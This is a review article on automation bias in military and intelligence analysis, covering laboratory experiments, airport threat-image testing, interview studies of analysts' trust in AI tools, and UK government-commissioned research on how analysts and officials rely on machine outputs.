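# Reliance on machine outputs in working intelligence units: interview studies, field accounts and strike inquiries

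## What automation bias is and how it could be measured in an intelligence unit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led a person to question it. Psychologists studied it early on in aviation, where flight computers had taken over much of the instrument monitoring, and in medicine. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now face the same problem when software marks vehicles in drone video or ranks intercepted phone calls and analysts decide what to make of the results. Most of what researchers know about the bias comes from experiments with students, pilots, clinicians and members of the public. The evidence from working intelligence units consists of interviews, testimony and official inquiries, with hardly any measurements.

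### Errors, trust and reliance

A machine output is anything a system gives an analyst as a result, such as a box around a vehicle, a label, a score, a ranking or a summary. In automation bias, a person stops checking because the machine seems to be doing it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe the bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

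Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. For example, an analyst watching video might miss a missile launcher under netting because the detector drew no box around it. People make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without verifying it, or against what their other instruments show. For example, an analyst might report a missile launcher because the detector gave that label to a water tanker.

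Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as over-reliance on an automated system, even in the face of contradictory information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two forms, both of which fit this definition. In weak automation bias, users never consult the contradicting evidence although it is within easy reach. In strong automation bias, they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. Both can lead to the same wrong report, but the remedies probably differ. More time per item might help an analyst who never opened the second camera feed, but it would do little for one who looked at the feed and trusted the software instead.

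The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means ignoring or switching off a machine output that would have helped. A unit can have both problems at once, accepting false detections of one kind of object while discarding correct detections of another.

Trust and reliance also differ, and much of the evidence from the field concerns only trust. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with the output. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how personality, culture, past experience and the situation at hand shape trust, and notes that researchers often measure it by survey. Skitka's students guessed that their aid gave correct directives about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so on average they trusted it too little. They still followed it into most of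 the errors she had planted. The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* measured trust and reliance separately. Some participants answered a survey about their attitudes to AI, and a week later all 2,784 had to accept or flag figures that an AI had extracted from company reports.

Reliance on a system should match what the system can do, which Konaev and colleagues call calibration. Heavy reliance can therefore be appropriate. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy instructs to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. To show that analysts rely too heavily on a tool, a study also needs evidence of how good the tool is.

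### How a unit works with machine outputs

Intelligence units turned to automation because they collect far more data than they can look at. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations*, Cook (2021), then a colonel in the Royal Canadian Air Force, cites a 2014 RAND Corporation estimate that analysts had access to as little as 5% of the data from intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR). He also cites Robert Cardillo, director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency from 2014, who estimated that with its existing methods the agency would need eight million more analysts to get through the drone video it expected over the next 20 years.

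Analysts often work from full-motion video, the continuous picture a drone sends back while it circles over a town or a road. Without automation, they watch the screen in shifts and write down what they see, such as a white pickup arriving and two men getting out. Turning this footage into a report that others can use is called exploitation. With automation, a detector scans the frames and draws a box around anything that resembles the objects in its training images, as the algorithms of the Pentagon's Project Maven do for people, vehicles and buildings. Each box has a label and a confidence score. The unit or the supplier sets a confidence threshold, and the analyst sees only the detections that score above it. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer real objects unmarked but adds false boxes. The choice may also affect how analysts behave. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) note in *Automation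 Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that in earlier research an aid's misses and false alarms affected its users differently.

The analyst then confirms or rejects each box, which can take a glance or ten minutes of rewinding the video, comparing it with yesterday's footage and asking the drone crew for another angle. Software ranks intercepted calls by likely importance. Analysts listen from the top of the list, and their shift ends before they reach the bottom. Nobody hears or rejects the remaining calls, so a poor ranking produces omission errors that look like an ordinary backlog.

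Whatever survives goes into a report, perhaps as one line listing two armed pickups at a compound, with a time and a grid reference. An all-source analyst, who combines several kinds of intelligence into one assessment, compares that line with a phone intercept and an informant's account, and a commander reads the result. Neither has seen the video. The line doesn't have to include the detector's score, or any sign that a detector was involved. If the drone was over the compound only because software had ranked a certain phone near the top of a list, the intercept and the video can look like two independent sources even though the same software output led to both.

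Cook sees this as a change in the job, from sifting raw data to responding to "cues, alerts, and conclusions". He favours the change but warns that people who work from automated cues attend to the evidence in front of them and overlook what is absent, which in effect describes the omission error.

### What laboratory experiments do and find

Most experiments on automation bias follow the same design. The experimenter knows the right answer for every item, gives people an aid that is usually right, makes it wrong on a few chosen items, and counts how often people make the same error. In the better experiments, a control group does the same task without the aid. Participants mostly work alone for an hour or so and get quick feedback.

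Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft for a little over an hour while they monitored gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average (omission errors), and students without it missed 0.18. (Her discussion puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65%, although the means imply 59%.) The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average (commission errors), although they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. Yet over all 100 events the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. In a further experiment she tested having a second person check, a safeguard many organisations depend on, and two-person crews made as many errors as people working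 alone. Reminding people to verify made no difference either. Training about the bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but left omission errors unchanged. Medical software shows a similar pattern. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and preregistered the study by filing their hypotheses before collecting data. Each respondent had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Respondents first completed five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven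 or ten seconds to answer, and the picture hid some or all of the identifying features. After answering, most respondents saw a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the suggestion was right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% in the middle range and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn read this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Respondents with a perfect practice score switched on the AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for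 those who got every practice round wrong.

There are good reasons to be careful about applying these figures to analysts. Many of the suggestions were correct, so switching was not necessarily an error. The average respondent got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, where guessing would give 2.5, and it is sensible for someone who can barely do a task to take advice on it. The linear regressions explain at most 2% of the variation in switching. Above all, the respondents were members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend this choice by arguing that junior personnel do this sort of identification and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from other adults. That seems doubtful for an analyst who has watched the same valley for six months, and they suggest studying people directly involved in military work as a next step.

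### What a measurement in a working unit needs

For every round, Horowitz and Kahn had three records that a working unit rarely has together: what the aircraft was, what the adviser had suggested, and what the respondent had answered before seeing the suggestion.

To measure automation bias, a working unit needs ground truth, meaning what was really there, established independently of the machine and the analyst. A second analyst's opinion does not qualify if that analyst saw the same box drawn by the machine. The unit also needs a log of what the machine showed at the moment of decision, including the boxes, scores, threshold and software version, because a later version may mark the same footage differently. Finally, it needs an estimate of what analysts would have concluded without the machine.

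Without these, the easiest figure for a unit to produce is the acceptance rate, the share of machine outputs that a human reviewer approves. In a hypothetical unit, a detector produces 1,000 detections in a week and the analysts accept 980. If 900 of the detections are correct, the analysts accepted between 80 and 100 of the 100 false ones, because they rejected only 20 items in total. If 990 are correct, they accepted between none and all of the 10 false ones.

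| | 900 correct, 100 false | 990 correct, 10 false |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 98% | 98% |
| False detections accepted | 80 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
| Correct detections rejected | 0 to 20 | 10 to 20 |

In general, if analysts accept *A* of *N* detections and *T* of the *N* are correct, the number of false detections they accepted lies between *A* − *T* (or zero, if that is negative) and *N* − *T* (or *A*, if that is smaller). The acceptance rate is calculated from *A* and *N* alone. In the bottom row of the table, 990 detections are correct and ten are false. An analyst who studies each box, catches all ten false ones and rejects ten real but blurred vehicles would have an acceptance rate of 98%, and so would one who rejects every fiftieth item without looking. The rate also conceals under-reliance, since the analysts in that row must have rejected at least ten correct detections.

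Ground truth would show which column applies, but not how much of the error to blame on the machine. Suppose that analysts who watched the same video without the boxes would have misjudged 30 of the 100 false objects, because from 5,000 metres a farm trailer with a pipe on it looks like a rocket launcher. Automation bias can then account only for the excess over 30, which is 50 to 70 objects. In the other case, the same 30% error rate would mean three errors among the ten false objects. The aided analysts accepted between none and ten, so the effect of the detector ranges from three fewer errors than unaided work to seven more.

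Even the excess is only an upper limit on automation bias, which Horowitz and Kahn define as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability warrants. An analyst who cannot make out a shape, and knows that the detector is right nine times in ten, is reasonable to accept its box, even though the box will sometimes be wrong. Those errors count as bias only if evidence within the analyst's reach, such as a sharper frame a few seconds later, contradicted the box, and someone has to review the cases to find out.

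Omission errors need a separate count because they do not appear among the 1,000 detections. Suppose the detector failed to mark 50 real vehicles. If unaided analysts would have found 40 of them and analysts working from the boxes found 15, the second group missed 25 more. Counting these errors requires ground truth for the whole video, including the hours in which the software marked nothing.

Experimenters measure unaided judgement with a control group or by asking for an answer before the aid appears. A working unit could do either, or could switch off the detector for a random sample of the footage. All three methods take up analysts' time, which was already short in the organisations that installed the detector.

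### Why such figures rarely appear

Secrecy is the most obvious reason. A detector's error rates, broken down by type of object, would help an adversary hide from it. Even civilian agencies withhold figures of this kind. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a version of its classified January 2019 report on airport security, it left out the results of covert checkpoint tests.

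Often there would be little to publish anyway, because the unit never learns whether its analysts were right. When an analyst reports a weapons cache in a house, nobody learns what was inside unless someone raids it, and bombing the house destroys the evidence. Corrections that do arrive tend to come from cases that went badly enough for someone to investigate, so they are not a representative sample of a unit's work. They also arrive months later, whereas participants in an experiment get feedback within seconds.

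Incomplete logs also make automation bias hard to measure. A review tool may record that an analyst rejected an output but not why, or what else the analyst had open at the time. Even required records can be missing. GAO found that some US airports had not submitted all their screeners' detection-test results, although the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required them to. Agencies also sometimes measure only the machine's performance. In 2014 GAO found that the TSA had evaluated body scanners with automatic threat recognition without accounting for how well operators resolved the alarms. Most of what reaches the public from intelligence work, including the approval times that Israeli officers have described, covers what analysts did with machine outputs but not how they perform without them.

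### Planted errors

Airports use a practice called Threat Image Projection, which yields ground truth item by item during ordinary work. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional, and the screener then inspects the bag again with the fictional image removed. If the screener lets the bag go, the system logs a miss. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the introduction of Threat Image Projection at US checkpoints, where new scanners would insert threat images at random and record how screeners responded. Many countries now require it. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job.

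In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed four years of these logs from one European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. They checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through in their baggage. The screeners found the item in 79% of those tests, and those who did better on planted images also did better with real items. But it took about 100 planted images per screener before differences between scores mostly reflected differences between people. At the airport's rate of 2.9 planted images per 100 bags, each screener would have to check about 3,400 bags to see that many.

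The planted images are also easier to detect than real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the artefacts will score well and may search less carefully for actual bombs. Buser and colleagues also found higher hit rates on planted images than in the covert tests, so a planted test probably makes screeners look better than they are. Planted tests also record only hits and misses, and the airport's system kept no usable count of false alarms.

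The X-ray machines in that study had no automated explosive detection, so the logs record how well people search unaided. Intelligence units lack that baseline, but it doesn't measure automation bias. To measure the bias, a unit would have to plant errors in the detector's output, adding false boxes to test for commission errors and deleting boxes to test for omission errors. Skitka tested her students this way, with six wrong prompts and six missing ones.

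A live intelligence unit could not simply copy the airports' method. An airport screener learns within a second that the gun was fictional, and the bag is still on the belt for another look. A fictional launcher in drone video might reach a commander in a report before anyone withdrew it, and deleting one of the machine's boxes might cause analysts to miss a real launcher. Planting the errors in recorded footage of places where troops later established what was there would avoid the danger, but the analysts would probably guess that it was a test and might look harder than they do on an ordinary night shift.

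## Interviews with US intelligence professionals about gaining and losing trust in AI

Few intelligence units record how often their analysts make errors by following a machine output, but researchers can ask the analysts what happened. In the United States, Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper asked intelligence professionals to describe a time when they had gained or lost trust in an AI system. Both researchers worked at the company Sonalysts in a laboratory for human factors, the study of how well equipment suits the people who use it. They published their main results in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022). "Naturalistic" means that they studied people's experience of their own work, with its missing information and time pressure, instead of giving them a task in a laboratory.

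The study covers 30 incidents described by 29 people. Some were analysts and others were collectors, who gather raw intelligence. Between them they had worked in many organisations across the US military and intelligence agencies. The systems they described included software that classified threats, nominated targets, flagged text, coloured a map by danger or made predictions from political and economic data. The US Army funded part of the study.

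### The critical incident technique

The critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954, is an interview method in which people recount specific past events in detail. Analysts asked about one particular night have to say what a tool showed, what they did about it and how it turned out, whereas a general question about whether they trust the tool tends to get an opinion. Researchers then look for factors that recur across the accounts.

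Dorton and Stanley (2023) printed an interview script in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, a report for the non-profit research organisation MITRE. They made it by cutting questions that had not proved informative from the 2022 study's script.

1. The interviewer asks the participant to think of an AI system from their work that they really trust or do not trust, and then of a defining event, or series of events, in which they gained or lost that trust.
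2. The participant gives the system a name of up to three words and describes what it did, what training they had on it, and whether it took over tasks they used to do. They also rate how critical the task was from 1 to 10, where 10 means that a failure would cause deaths or sink the mission.
3. The interviewer asks how long ago the incident happened, and the participant then tells the story, which takes up most of the interview. Afterwards the interviewer asks whether it was clear why the AI did what it did, and whether the participant now does anything differently. The participant also rates their trust before and after the incident. On this scale, 0 means assuming that everything the AI does is wrong and 10 means assuming that it is all correct.
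4. The participant rates their trust today. Those who lost trust say what they wish they had known and what would raise their rating to 10. Those who gained trust say what would bring it down to 0 or 1.

Dorton and Stanley's own eight interviews took about 30 to 45 minutes each.

To turn stories into counts, the researchers code them. For each story, a coder goes through a list of factors from earlier research on trust, such as usability or reputation, and marks each one as present or absent. Dorton and Stanley report that in the 2022 study the coders worked independently, settled their disagreements afterwards and calculated how far they had agreed. The standard statistic for this, and the one whose source they cite, is Cohen's kappa:

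κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of incidents on which two coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder marks one factor as present in 24 of 30 incidents, and they agree on 26 of the 30, or 87%. Two coders who each picked 24 incidents at random would agree on 68% of them on average, so kappa is only about 0.58. Even a high kappa shows only that two researchers read the stories the same way, not that the participants remembered the events correctly.

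### The reasons people gave

An early count covers nine of the incidents, all from naval intelligence. Dorton and Harper, in *Trustable AI*, an article of 2021, compared four stories about gaining trust with five about losing it:

| Factor | Trust gained (4 stories) | Trust lost (5 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability (understanding what the AI is doing and why) | 3 | 5 |
| Utility (usefulness for the task) | 3 | 3 |
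| Reputation (endorsement by other people) | 2 | 0 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Explainability affected how people used the tools. One ship's captain did not know whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice. A search-and-rescue team could not find the errors in a map product because nobody understood the theory behind it. By contrast, analysts who understood an algorithm could keep using it after it had been wrong, because they knew why it had been wrong.

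In the full set of 30, Dorton and Harper again found explainability among the most prominent factors, now along with the AI's performance. Most incidents involved two or more factors. The 2021 list has no factor called "performance", so the new category probably includes some of what the earlier list split between utility and errors.

These counts show what people mention when their trust has changed. Identifying the causes would require a comparison with periods of work in which trust stayed the same. If most naval software is hard to understand, poor explainability will come up in nearly every story, whatever actually changed the person's mind. There are also only nine stories, so each one that mentions a factor adds 11 percentage points to that factor's share.

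Some of the reasons for trusting AI raise concerns about automation bias. One participant in the 2022 study trusted a text-flagging tool more after seeing which words and phrases it looked for, because they seemed the right ones. But a user can't tell from those words how often the tool is wrong. Another user gained trust in a tool with poor accuracy because it could find real threats in more data than anyone could read. "I had nothing to lose by using the tool," the user said. This is a fair argument if nobody would otherwise have looked at the data and someone checks each alert, but not if managers use the tool's coverage to justify cutting the hours analysts spend on their own searches.

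### What people did with the outputs

One incident in Dorton and Harper's 2021 article comes close to a textbook commission error. An aircraft carrier was off the coast of Virginia, completing its qualifications before a deployment. While the watch supervisor was on a toilet break, a junior sailor on watch reported a dangerous aerial threat to the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the ship's immediate defence. The officer nearly sent the whole crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there, given the ship's position, the distance and other intelligence about where the threat was.

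The software's programmers had set it to label each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor did not know this, and the display gave no reason for the label. There was contradicting evidence on the ship, as the definition of automation bias requires. But it is unclear from the account whether the sailor could see that evidence or had the experience to interpret it, so the incident could be a case of automation bias or of poor training on a rule that produces false alarms by design.

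After the wrong report, the officer lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their entire section, who needed nearly half the deployment to win it back. Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat as a result. The sailor became afraid to make decisive calls. An experiment that scores one person's responses to one aid would record the wrong report but none of these effects.

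By contrast, a signals intelligence collector in the same article treated a system as a "tipper", which tells a person where to look, because the collector knew it was good at noticing signals but poor at classifying them. Dorton and Stanley also quote a user, perhaps from the same team, who says they mostly ignored the system's identifications and relied on it for detection. The team divided its work accordingly. This selective reliance protects against commission errors about what a signal is. It protects less against omission errors, since a signal that the system does not notice may never reach a human classifier.

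In the third case, the system ran constantly while the vessel was at sea but produced an output only when it picked up something of interest, so the crew thought it was broken. Once it had found something, they used it extensively and felt calmer during the quiet stretches, because they trusted the indicators that it was working. They had good reason to believe that the equipment was on and able to detect, but one detection is very weak evidence of how many contacts the system misses. If the crew went on to treat a lack of output as proof that the sea was empty, they would risk the same omission errors that laboratory participants make when an aid gives no prompt.

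Some operators have objected to losing the means of catching such errors. In one of the 2023 interviews, a military user described a new display that fused several sources of data and hid the raw signals. Operators had used faint signals in the raw data to spot what the AI was missing: "Something's there but it hasn't tripped the computer." They protested, and the developers put the raw data back.

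### Trust after a failure

*Adaptations to Trust Incidents with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a conference paper by Dorton, Harper and Neville, describes how people change their work after such incidents. Dorton and Stanley quote several examples from it. After one system failed, its users began to check every line of data before they ran it, which took a great deal of extra work. In another example, a reviewer began asking analysts to change one input and see whether the output responded as it should. The reviewer said analysts had learned to include this check in a briefing if they knew who would be reviewing it, and meant this as a sign that the practice had caught on. But analysts may also skip the check when someone else is reviewing, and an experiment that gives every participant the same instructions would not reveal that.

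Trust can also return without any such work. Dorton and Harper's *Self-Repairing and/or Buoyant Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines this possibility. Participants rate their trust before the incident, after it and at the time of the interview, so the ratings can show a recovery even if nobody set out to repair the damage. In the example Dorton and Stanley take from the paper, users assumed that a system had improved over time, though they had no evidence of it. One said, "I would have assumed the [AI developers] had done their due diligence."

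That assumption may often be right, since developers do fix software. But users can't know from the passage of time alone whether a fault has been fixed, and someone who returns to a tool after a year away may rely on it as heavily as before the failure. The later interviews also contain the opposite pattern. A drone operator said that after a failure with no clear cause, trust did not return even if the system was working. A drone pilot wanted to reset their trust whenever the software changed, although they had flown the drone many times. In the 2022 study, one analyst who had lost trust found the system so awkward that they used it less and less, which left them few chances to see whether it had improved.

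Laboratory studies can examine how trust is repaired within a session. Skitka's student participants used their aid for a little over an hour, with no updates, no long absence and no rumours about what the developers had fixed. Trust that recovers because people assume a system has been fixed takes longer to return, and it depends on their believing that someone is maintaining the system.

### Other people in the system

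In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) went back to the 30 incidents to look for cases in which a person's trust depended on how other people had dealt with the AI. He calls this trust "supradyadic" because it extends beyond the pair, or dyad, of user and machine. He found 27 such interactions and sorted them by when they happened.

Seventeen of the incidents took place before the participant used the system. In ten of them, trust rose because users or subject experts had helped to build the system, or fell because they had not. Seven concerned the data. One participant had watched an agency use inexperienced people to label training examples and forbid them to answer "I don't know", so their guesses went into the training set as ground truth. A participant in an experiment, who sees only the finished detector, could not know this. The suspicion may well have been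 justified, and if so, the lower trust rating was better calibrated.

Seven interactions happened while people were using the system. In four, the participant's trust depended on whether people not using the AI confirmed its output, for example when another intelligence cell reported that a threat was in the area. This is a sensible check, though the other cell could also be wrong. In one interaction, trust rose because a technician across the hallway could fix faults. In the other two, participants lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on the AI and no longer learned to do the analysis by hand, so they "aren't able to pick out errors".

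These two accounts are the closest the interviews come to observing automation bias in a unit over several years. Comparing people with and without an aid, as Skitka did, assumes that unaided ability stays fixed, but in the units described here, using the tool had weakened it. If such a unit switched off its detector to measure the difference, its analysts would do badly, and the unit might conclude that the tool was more valuable than it had been when it arrived.

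The last three interactions took place after the AI had been used. In one case, a system gave a quick, rough estimate of a quantity. Experienced analysts knew what the estimate was for, but newer users passed it up the chain of command as fact. The careful answer took a month or longer and came as a range, which disappointed people who had already taken up the single figure. The analysts had to tell those people to go back to their own bosses and admit the mistake. The bosses had received the machine output second-hand and probably could not see how uncertain it was. Laboratory experiments on automation bias generally end when the participant answers, which is the point where this error began.

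Another participant could not tell why an alert had never come. The AI might have missed the object, or it might have flagged the object and a person had decided that it did not meet the criteria. Colleagues who cannot distinguish these cases may blame the AI for a human judgement, or a person for the AI's error. Logs of who dismissed each alert, and why, would show which had happened.

Human review can also raise trust when it should not. In the 2022 study, one participant was much more confident in a targeting system because a person had to approve each entity it nominated. That confidence is reasonable if the reviewer checks independently, but a second person is a weak safeguard if both people see the same prompt, as with Skitka's two-person crews.

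Dorton did the thematic analysis himself and reports no second coder. He suggests that some of the cases might be about a system's fitness for its work rather than trust, and that a complaint about bad training data may be a complaint about performance. He also proposes a formula in which a user's trust depends on *m* factors between the user and the system plus *n* interactions involving other people. He does not specify or estimate the function, and he calls the idea a "folk theory". The interviews support the weaker claim that interactions involving other people affect trust. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, has since made a related argument about military command, urging armed forces to consider the "cognitive fit" of the human-machine team as well as the reliability of the model.

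### What people cannot report

The interviews can't show how common automation bias is. Interviewers asked participants for a system they strongly trusted or distrusted, and then for a defining event, which favors dramatic stories. An analyst who accepts 40 correct detections and one false one during a routine shift will not remember it as an incident. The counts also can't be converted into rates, because nobody recorded how many machine outputs the 29 participants had handled over their careers.

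People are least able to describe the errors that matter most. Analysts who act on a false detection and never learn the truth cannot report the error, and may even remember the event as evidence that the tool works. Omission errors are even harder to recall, because analysts cannot remember a vehicle that neither they nor the software noticed. Interviews therefore pick up errors that someone caught, as the tactical action officer did. The main way round this is to ask people about their colleagues, whose mistakes they do see. The accounts of fading skills came from questions of this kind.

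Memory may also distort the trust ratings. Participants give the before, after and present scores in a single interview, when they already know how things turned out. Someone who lost trust in a system may remember having had doubts all along, or may exaggerate their earlier confidence because it makes a better story. Some ratings will be accurate, but researchers using this method cannot tell which ones. Asking for a score every month would avoid this problem, but it would also remind people to think about trust.

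The study records trust more than reliance, and the participants did not all mean the same thing by trust. One all-source analyst said of a tool, "if I can't use this tool it's a mission failure for me". This describes dependence, and the analyst might have used the tool even if they doubted it. Users of a geospatial system believed its outputs were correct but lost trust in it because they did not know what to do about a red area on its map. An experienced analyst still valued a tool but lost trust in other people's use of it. The same score of 4 could reflect doubts about accuracy, usefulness or colleagues, and each would have a different effect on what an analyst accepts.

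The best evidence of reliance in the interviews comes from the question about what people now do differently. Answers such as checking each line of data or ignoring the identifications describe behaviour, so they are more informative than the ratings. But these are the participants' own accounts, and no log confirms that the analyst still checks each line.

Dorton and Stanley accept that many people who want more trust in AI are really after adoption, reliance or safety, but they keep trust as their subject because it affects all three. This is defensible for their purpose, which is to write questions for developers. They used 67 incidents (the eight new interviews, 29 cases from earlier work and 30 from a public database of AI failures) to write 53 groups of questions, such as how novices will notice a fault that an expert would see. A single real incident is enough to justify asking a developer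 such a question, and they don't claim to show how common any problem is. The incidents are a poor guide to how people respond to any one technology, because Dorton and Stanley also counted rule-based systems as AI and found that users often could not say what kind of software they had been using.

Later writers have criticised the lists of factors that this kind of coding depends on. *Trusting as an Emergent* (2024) proposes treating trust as something that emerges as people work with a system, instead of listing factors and trying to design trust in. This fits the interviews better than the factor counts do, since most incidents involved several factors at once and trust kept changing afterwards. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers examine trust too narrowly and should use more naturalistic methods. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) argues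 for studying adoption in the defence workplaces where people use AI.

More interviews of the same design would collect more stories but would not reveal the errors that went unnoticed. An observer who sat with a shift could record which outputs analysts accepted, rejected or scrolled past, including routine decisions that nobody would remember later. The observer would still need ground truth to know which decisions were wrong.

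## UK government-commissioned interviews and a simulated crisis

Dorton and Harper asked American intelligence professionals about events they had experienced. In three studies published between 2020 and 2024, researchers in the United Kingdom asked instead what analysts and the officials who read their reports would need before they relied on AI. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the first study, and commissioned the last with the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which prepares all-source assessments for the government. For the last study, the researchers also ran a simulated crisis and watched how 16 senior officials handled an AI system's results, so it offers some evidence of behaviour as well as opinion.

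### The 2020 study for GCHQ

Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*, report the study they did for GCHQ at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. They held confidential interviews and focus groups with people from across the national security community, and also consulted police forces, military organisations, companies, lawyers, academics and civil society groups. They don't give the number of participants and often could not name a source for a finding, so readers often can't tell how many people made a point or what their roles were. They omitted or sanitised some material in consultation with their project partners, but write that this did not influence their conclusions.

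Their account of how GCHQ handles bulk data is relevant to omission errors. It draws on senior lawyer Lord Anderson's 2016 review of the agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. At that time GCHQ chose which communication links to intercept, discarded the traffic least likely to be useful and ran queries on the rest. Analysts then judged which results to open, and examined only those. Babuta and colleagues expect AI to improve this screening, but no analyst, however sceptical, would see a message that the software had wrongly discarded. They warn that a system built on historical data may reveal only threats that resemble earlier ones, and may screen out relevant details about a case because they were not statistically significant in the old records.

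They also name over-reliance as a risk, because operators might "defer" to an algorithm at the expense of their own judgement, which would make the decision automatic in practice. The footnote to this sentence cites published work on policing, weapons and medicine but no interviews, perhaps for confidentiality, so the sentence is weak evidence that anyone in a British agency had seen this happen.

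The main safeguard Babuta and colleagues propose is for analysts to treat an AI output as another source of information and weigh it alongside their own judgement. An analyst can judge a human informant by their access, motives and track record, but to judge a classifier in the same way, the analyst needs its error rates on similar material. They therefore recommend testing tools in live operations, agreeing standard terms for error rates and designing systems so that people without technical training can interpret the margins of error.

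How far analysts should defer to software also depends on which is more accurate. Babuta and colleagues cite research since the 1950s in which statistical forecasts usually beat unstructured expert judgement, but they doubt that this applies to predicting whether a particular person will commit a terrorist attack. Attacks are rare, attackers have no consistent profile, and an average accuracy rate across many people can be misleading about any one of them. They recommend using software to gather and flag information for people to review, instead of to predict what individuals will do. If they are right, an analyst who overrides a terrorism risk score may be showing good judgement, and researchers would be wrong to count every such override as under-reliance.

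### Explanations for different users

In December 2022, Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Alexander Babuta published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). According to a UKAuthority news report, *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, they consulted people involved in this work and found that how analysts handle a model's output depends heavily on context. They also found that explanations of machine learning tended to focus on the mathematics, and recommended tailoring them to the user's expertise.

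For example, some software matches a voice on an intercepted call to a known person. The data scientist who maintains it needs its error rates for each language and type of phone line. The analyst listening to the call needs to know whether the software can handle a bad line and two people talking at once. An oversight body probably cares more about whose calls the software searched, and under what legal authority. A single page of statistics would serve the data scientist best, but the analyst would still have to guess how well the software handles that call.

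Knack told UKAuthority that the challenge was to present enough technical information for users to "maintain the appropriate level of trust in the system". Calibrating trust in this way means that a good explanation should sometimes lower it. Analysts may like an explanation that doesn't do this, as the text-flagging tool in the US interviews showed. CREST's report *Understanding the problem of explanation when using AI in intelligence analysis* treats cooperation between people and software as one of many interactions in a larger system. People also cooperate with one another, for example, and may choose the data that the algorithms use.

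The CETaS researchers also recommended that analysts help test prototypes, and that developers build machine learning into the tools and routines analysts already have. The UK Government's guide *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* similarly advises taking technology out of the laboratory and into places where "it's messy and hard to know what's going on". Both recommendations would help show whether analysts can use a tool, but not whether they rely on it too heavily.

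### The 2023 interviews and the UK's analytical standards

*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that CETaS did for the JIO and GCHQ between June 2023 and January 2024. The researchers asked how analysts should present senior officials and ministers with AI-enriched intelligence, meaning insights that come partly or wholly from machine learning or generative AI. Thirty intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other government officials took part in interviews and focus groups. The researchers also reviewed the literature and consulted a few experts from universities and industry.

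The interviews show a range of views but not how common each one was. Many points in the report rest on a single interview, and Hughes and colleagues do not say how many of the 30 participants were working analysts. Because the report is unclassified, they also could not discuss how far assessment bodies were already using AI. Some participants may have been describing tools they used every day, and others tools they only expected to have.

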